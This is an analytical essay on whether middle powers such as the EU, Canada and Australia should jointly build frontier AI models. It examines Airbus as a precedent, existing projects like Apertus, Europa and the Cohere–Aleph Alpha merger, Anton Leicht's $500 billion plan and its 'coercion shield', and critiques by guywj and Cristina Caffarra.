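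Airbus also had an easier market. There were few airlines, and governments owned many of them and could encourage them to buy European aircraft. Air France was the A300's first customer. AI has hundreds of millions of users, who can download open models for free. Tan and colleagues acknowledge these differences in an appendix and conclude that governments will have to rely mainly on supplying compute, people and base models. Public purchasing could still provide the first customers.

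An airline that changes manufacturer must retrain its pilots and restock its spare parts, whereas a business can often switch AI models by changing a few lines of software. A joint developer with a good enough model would therefore not need thirty years to win customers, though it could lose them just as fast.

Airbus also depended on American suppliers. The A300 flew on engines from General Electric, which also supplied McDonnell Douglas. But Airbus could turn to Rolls-Royce for engines, while a joint AI developer has no European equivalent of Nvidia. The Oxford memo says in a note that its plans assume continued access to advanced hardware, much of which American companies sell. Washington could therefore stop the project from expanding. It would find it harder to disable chips already installed, so a member state that owned both its model and its data centre would be safer than a country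 renting access to Anthropic's models was in June 2026.

### The nearest existing projects

No joint developer on this scale exists, but three smaller projects each have some of its features.

Apertus is the closest to the free base models that Taylor and Tan want. Two Swiss federal universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It was a national project until after training, when public and private data centres in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia offered computing power so that anyone could use it. This shows that organisations in several countries can share the running of a model without a treaty. But training a model is much harder to divide up than running one, and Taylor and Tan themselves say middle powers still have to close the gap with the frontier.

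The Europa consortium is trying to train a large open model. In February, the European Commission invited bids for an open model that would outperform the best systems on a range of tasks, offering the winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026). In June it chose Europa, led by the Milan company Domyn. The model will work in all 24 official EU languages, and the competition called for more than 400 billion parameters (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Marchandon reported for Reuters, in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, that Domyn set up the consortium with Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, and has promised to release the model by June 2027. Domyn would not disclose the project's funding.

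Compute is a better guide than the number of parameters to how good the model will be. Domyn has already built models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*, but has not become a serious rival to OpenAI. Even if EuroHPC had four times as many chips as Jupiter, 2.5% of them would be only 2,400. A year of training on those chips would probably be enough to surpass GPT-4, released in 2023, but a single EU gigafactory would have more than forty times as many. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, replies that Europe has enough compute because training a model takes far less than serving hundreds of millions of users. This is true of a single training run, but leading developers also need compute for the many experiments and failed runs that come before a successful one.

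In August, Domyn also raised about $1.1 billion, some 90% of it debt, to expand its own supercomputer with nearly 6,000 Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt*). Its yearly revenue was in the tens of millions, which is small for a company with that much debt. Lenders accept such terms because they can seize the hardware, so the deal is better evidence that Europe can finance data centres than that it can finance models. One of Domyn's backers is G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. A public prize therefore supports a private firm that partly depends on foreign capital, the situation that worried Tan and colleagues in the case of Silo AI.

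The merger of Cohere with Germany's Aleph Alpha looks most like Airbus. The two companies announced it in April 2026 and agreed terms in September. The combined company will have more than 1,000 employees and headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). In September the deal still needed regulators' approval, and the companies expected to complete it by the end of the year. Schwarz Group, Lidl's owner, committed €500 million in financing, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026).

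In practice, the merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha is closer to a takeover than a partnership of equals. Cohere's shareholders were to receive about 90% of the combined company, according to Infinity Compliance, which cites the German newspaper Handelsblatt. Aleph Alpha had already given up developing large language models, which supports the argument that national champions are too small to compete alone. The merger adds few resources for training a frontier model.

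On 29 October, the Canadian government announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, according to *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026). *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the money is part of a funding round in which Cohere hopes to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, with Nvidia among the other investors. At that valuation, the full investment would buy Canada roughly 4% of the company. A stake that small could not block a foreign takeover by itself, so the promise to stay Canadian, described in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026), may protect Canada more than its shares do.

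The Oxford memo also claims that banks, hospitals and governments will pay for AI that they can control and trust. Cohere sells models that such customers can run on their own computers, and its annual recurring revenue has reached $240 million, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site. The demand is real, but that revenue would cover less than a twentieth of the $6.6 billion training run that the memo projects for 2028.

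Cohere also competes in that market with Mistral, which raised €3 billion in September 2026 to pursue similar customers. Governments have encouraged companies to cooperate without asking them to merge. On 3 December the French president and the Dutch prime minister announced that eight large European groups had pledged to collaborate on AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

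## Anton Leicht's strategy, his $500 billion plan and the replies

The joint projects that Europe and Canada have started are far too small to train a leading model. In his June essay *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), Anton Leicht estimated that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment and writes the newsletter Threading the Needle. The plan is surprising coming from him, because he usually advises middle powers not to build frontier models at all.

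### Bottlenecks, imports and data centres

In January 2025 Leicht advised middle powers to stay out of an AI race they couldn't win. He said they should buy enough compute to run models domestically and otherwise invest in bottlenecks, which limit what cheap AI can achieve. For example, an AI system may design a vaccine, but somebody still has to manufacture it. Dutch lithography, Korean and Japanese robotics, and German factories are all bottlenecks of this kind.

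He expects Washington to value these assets because AI multiplies the output of whatever industry a country already has. If the United States leads China only narrowly, access to German or Japanese factories could be worth as much as a somewhat better model, and Washington might offer model access and military protection in return. A middle power that followed this advice would also still have better factories if AI disappointed. The main risk is that AI lets the United States expand its own industry so fast that it no longer needs its allies' industry. Leicht thinks this is possible but that Washington would be unwise to count on it.

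By 2026 Leicht was writing more about buying models. The archive of his *Threading the Needle* lists a 6 February piece, "Import Imperatives", on how and why middle powers should import frontier systems. A week later, in *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued that middle powers could lead the world in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Dean Ball has advised the White House on AI.

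Leicht would prefer to secure access to frontier models by trading data-centre capacity for it. In an interview published in July by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he suggested offering an AI company a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years. In return, the company would guarantee the country the same models that it sells on the American market. He would sign with companies rather than with the US government because the government tends to bring in unrelated demands, as when it raised food safety standards in talks over a technology deal with Britain. A company with billions invested in a country's data centres would also have a reason to lobby against restrictions on that country.

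Fable 5 was still offline when Leicht gave the interview. He called the episode a red herring because Americans had lost the model too, so access was still equal. Access stayed equal largely by luck, since a company able to check nationality quickly could have kept its American customers and cut off everyone else. Leicht's best reply is that his deals would give the company a strong reason to fight an order like that. He accepts that data centres won't be enough for models too dangerous for general sale, and that allied companies would have to meet American security standards, including on their ties to China.

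### What $500 billion would buy

*The Moonshot* starts from the possibility that such deals fail. Leicht wrote it days after the June cut-off, which he regards as collateral damage from a domestic American dispute. He argues that if frontier AI becomes decisive for economies and armies, and no deal can bind the American government, a state that wants certainty needs its own frontier model.

The core members would be the EU, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. They would fund a laboratory organised like a private company, because that is the only structure known to produce frontier models. A small group of founders would run it, and it would absorb the best teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere, but not the companies. Each government would appoint a "czar", a senior politician or official who explains the laboratory's needs to ministers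 and the ministers' limits to the laboratory. The czars would have expert staff but no part in technical decisions.

His estimates for the four years are as follows.

| Item | Cost ($ billion) | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, using 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political compensation | 80 | Electricity subsidies and payments to host regions and to people the project harms |
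| Staff | 65 | Just over 3,000 people, including compensation for shares they give up by leaving American companies |
| Interim compute | 25 | Rented chips and public supercomputers taken over from other researchers |
| Existing companies | 25 | The useful half of the members' AI sector |
| Energy | 13 | $3 billion for running costs, $10 billion for grids and power stations |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | American coding agents for the first 18 months |
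| Total | 486–511 | |

Leicht says that he is no expert on data centres and claims only to have the right order of magnitude. Some of his estimates look low. At the electricity price that the CFG think tank assumed for its CERN for AI, $3 billion would not run 5 gigawatts at full power for even a year. The $25 billion for existing companies would barely buy Cohere alone at the valuation it sought in October. The $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers looks high, since the salaries he proposes for them come to less than $5 billion over four years. These errors are small next to the cost of the chips, so whether the total is about right depends on that cost.

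The chip estimate assumes that the laboratory needs as much compute as one major American developer has scheduled. The laboratory would have few customers at first, but it would run thousands of experiments and use its own AI agents to write code. Its 3 million chips would be about 260 times EFAI's roughly 11,400. The two projects have different aims, however, since Leicht's laboratory would copy the approach that already works. He considers new approaches worth funding but too uncertain to base a state's security on.

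He expects the first model within months of the first data centres opening. It would be a few months behind the frontier, and a frontier model would follow within about two years of the launch. Much of the expertise would come from former employees of American companies, who would bring unpublished methods with them. He warns that this may soon stop working, because the companies are keeping more secrets from their own staff.

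The members could afford the cost, which, spread over four years, is about half a per cent of the combined annual GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia. As with Airbus, the governments would own a share of what they paid for. But the budget only covers reaching the frontier once, and Leicht thinks a frontier model would stay competitive for only about three months. Until the laboratory could sell its models widely, he thinks governments would have to keep subsidising it and perhaps protect it from American competition at home.

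### The coercion shield

More than half the budget would go on American chips and the buildings for them, so Washington could stop the project by refusing export licences. It has allowed some chip sales to China, but Leicht doesn't expect allies to get the same treatment. American officials worry that Chinese companies will learn to make better chips if they are refused American ones, whereas Europe would go without.

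His answer is a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the chips, the coalition would withhold supplies that American AI depends on, such as raw materials and the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that only ASML makes. With Japan and South Korea as members, it could also withhold memory chips. Leicht thinks this would work better than a Dutch threat alone, partly because Nvidia would suffer directly and has a lot of influence in Washington. The coalition would also be asking for little, since the American government would only have to permit sales that an American company wants to make.

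The shield works best if Washington doesn't take the project seriously. Leicht thinks it might not, because so many European attempts to catch up have failed. By the time Washington noticed that this one was succeeding, the chips might already be installed. But the project's leaders would have to convince their own treasuries that it will work without convincing Washington. The shield also doesn't protect members from retaliation in other areas, such as tariffs, intelligence sharing or support for Ukraine, and Leicht admits that AI policy offers no answer to this.

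Washington could also avoid a confrontation by offering members separate deals. Leicht imagines it offering Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls, and doubts that Britain would refuse. He thinks Japan and South Korea are also unlikely to be reliable members, because they depend on American security guarantees. Some British researchers are more hopeful. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* describes a proposal for a consortium with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. However, governments would face the American pressure, not the researchers who support the idea.

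To discourage defection, members would pay most of their share upfront, and a state that left would lose its stake. This would secure the project's funding but not its shield, because the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, could still refuse to join an embargo after paying in full. Without Japan and South Korea, the coalition would also have no major memory manufacturer, so the shield would depend heavily on one company and one government.

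### The dilemma for fast followers

A government put off by the price might settle for a fast follower, a developer whose models are several months behind the frontier. Leicht argues that this fails whether or not Washington restricts access to frontier models. If it does, and those models are as decisive as he fears, the follower's models would be too weak. The follower would probably also fall further behind, because it could no longer study the leading models or train on their outputs. If access stays open, the country can import better models and spend its money on putting them to use.

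Doing all the research independently but more slowly would cost almost as much as leading, and the developer would never have the best product to sell. Leicht also doubts that Washington would welcome an allied open-source follower as an alternative to Chinese models. If the follower stayed four months behind American companies, then four months after they developed a dangerous ability, everyone would have access to it and to a free substitute for the models they sell.

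The dilemma is less convincing when cut-offs are short or partial. A follower could have studied American models before and after the June suspension. During the suspension, a domestic model a few months behind would have been good enough for most businesses. A country that expected a suspension every year or two could sensibly import the best models and keep a weaker one in reserve. Europe already has a similar backup for satellite navigation. In a press release about a paper on AI export controls, the University of Surrey points out that the possibility of losing the American GPS signal was enough to make Europe fund its own system, Galileo.

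But unlike a satellite, a reserve model would need replacing every few months. In June, Anthropic's older models and open Chinese ones were also available as cheaper substitutes. A domestic follower would matter most if Washington suspended the older American models too, or for users such as defence ministries that won't run Chinese models. It would offer less protection against an attacker using the newest American system. The case for a follower as insurance therefore depends on keeping it cheap. Leicht agrees that governments should encourage such companies through ordinary economic policy, but he objects to making one the coalition's main project.

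### Leicht's verdict on his own plan

Leicht considers the plan coherent but writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen", because he does not expect cautious governments to stake their finances on a technology they regard as speculative. Still, he believes that no smaller plan would be enough if the frontier is decisive and the United States is unreliable. He offers the essay both to readers who want a blueprint and to those who will take it as proof that AI sovereignty costs too much.

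Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he was "not sold" on the project even as a goal. He prefers an alliance in which the United States builds the models and its allies supply what it lacks. He would switch to the project if Washington blocked the data-centre deals and governments showed a real will to pay. Reed, who conducted the interview, introduced it on the Effective Altruism Forum by writing that Leicht thinks middle powers should band together and build their own frontier models. That summary omits his conditions and his preference for the alliance.

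He also estimated that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, because chips are scarce, American companies are pulling ahead, and Washington is paying more attention. That would bring the total to $600 billion or more if the project started in December 2026.

### A leverage coalition first

*The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, a reply published on Substack, calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on the subject but warns that readers may take it as a reason to do nothing. The reply proposes a leverage coalition as the first step, and borrows a list of possible contributions from Judith Dada, who wrote about the idea in The Economist:

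- the Netherlands: ASML's machines
- South Korea: high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need
- Japan: other chip-making equipment
- Canada and Norway: energy
- Germany: industrial data
- Britain: technical talent and security expertise

Both plans could fail if Washington split off their members one by one. Keeping the coalition together is the hard part of each, so guywj would try that first, without spending $500 billion. If the bargaining worked, the members would save the money. If it worked only for a while, they could use the same alliance to build a model.

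ASML is a difficult example for this strategy, as guywj acknowledges, because the Netherlands got almost nothing for the company's monopoly. American governments pressed the Dutch to restrict sales to China, and they largely complied because the United States could retaliate through trade, finance and defence. But guywj argues that a group of countries would be harder to intimidate than one. This is plausible, and the Dutch experience doesn't refute it, since the Netherlands faced the pressure alone and never tried to withhold machines from American companies.

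An embargo would also be hard to target at the United States. Most EUV machines go to chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so stopping deliveries would hurt South Korea, a member the coalition badly needs, before it hurt the United States. ASML makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego, where Washington could stop their export. Other countries might also copy the tactic. The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (2026) that when everyone tries to use chokepoints, everyone becomes less secure.

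The trial would be cheaper than a moonshot but would have drawbacks. It needs Japan and South Korea from the start, whereas Leicht's laboratory could begin without them. It also requires more from Washington, which would have to guarantee access to models it considers dangerous rather than just let Nvidia sell chips. And if the members threatened an embargo and then backed down, the same threat would not be credible when they later needed it to protect a laboratory. If the members start with a demand they are prepared to enforce and the coalition holds together, it would be a better test of whether a moonshot is possible than anything governments have tried so far.

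### Factories as leverage, and Caffarra's attack

Leicht's later essay "Alliance Engine" proposes manufacturing as a source of leverage. The economist Cristina Caffarra summarises and attacks its argument in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, published in October 2026. By her account, Leicht wants European manufacturers to form joint ventures with American AI companies, and governments to subsidise these ventures and relax the rules on industrial data. Europe would supply data and expertise, and the Americans would supply models. Each side would need the other, so neither could easily take all the profit. The proposal is a more specific version of his 2025 advice about bottlenecks.

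Caffarra replies that need on both sides does not produce a fair split of the profits. In a second version of her critique, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she argues that profits go to whoever has more bargaining power, which depends on what each side could do if it walked away. Before signing, a German machine builder can choose among several suppliers. Once a model has absorbed the company's designs, prices and customer contracts, and production depends on it, leaving becomes very expensive and the supplier can raise its price. A contract might forbid this, but she thinks long-term contracts are rarely enforceable as circumstances change. She adds that European businesses were also promised fair terms when they came to depend on American search engines and app stores.

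This is a serious objection to Leicht's version of leverage. A manufacturer that loses its only model may have to stop production, while the AI company still has many other customers. Governments could reduce this imbalance by negotiating for a whole industry, but they would have to do so before the factories became dependent.

Caffarra's evidence also suggests a way out of the trap. She points out that open models, many of them Chinese, have narrowed the gap with American ones and that European companies already use them. If these are good enough for factory work, a manufacturer can threaten to switch to one, and its American supplier has to offer reasonable terms. Leicht warned in 2025 against relying on open models, because governments may restrict their release and running them takes a lot of compute. Caffarra wants Europe to build that compute itself. Her approach would cost far less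 than Leicht's moonshot if open models keep up, but it would leave Europe exposed if they fall behind. In the meantime, a manufacturer that uses an American model can protect itself by keeping its process data in its own systems and regularly testing whether an open model could replace it.
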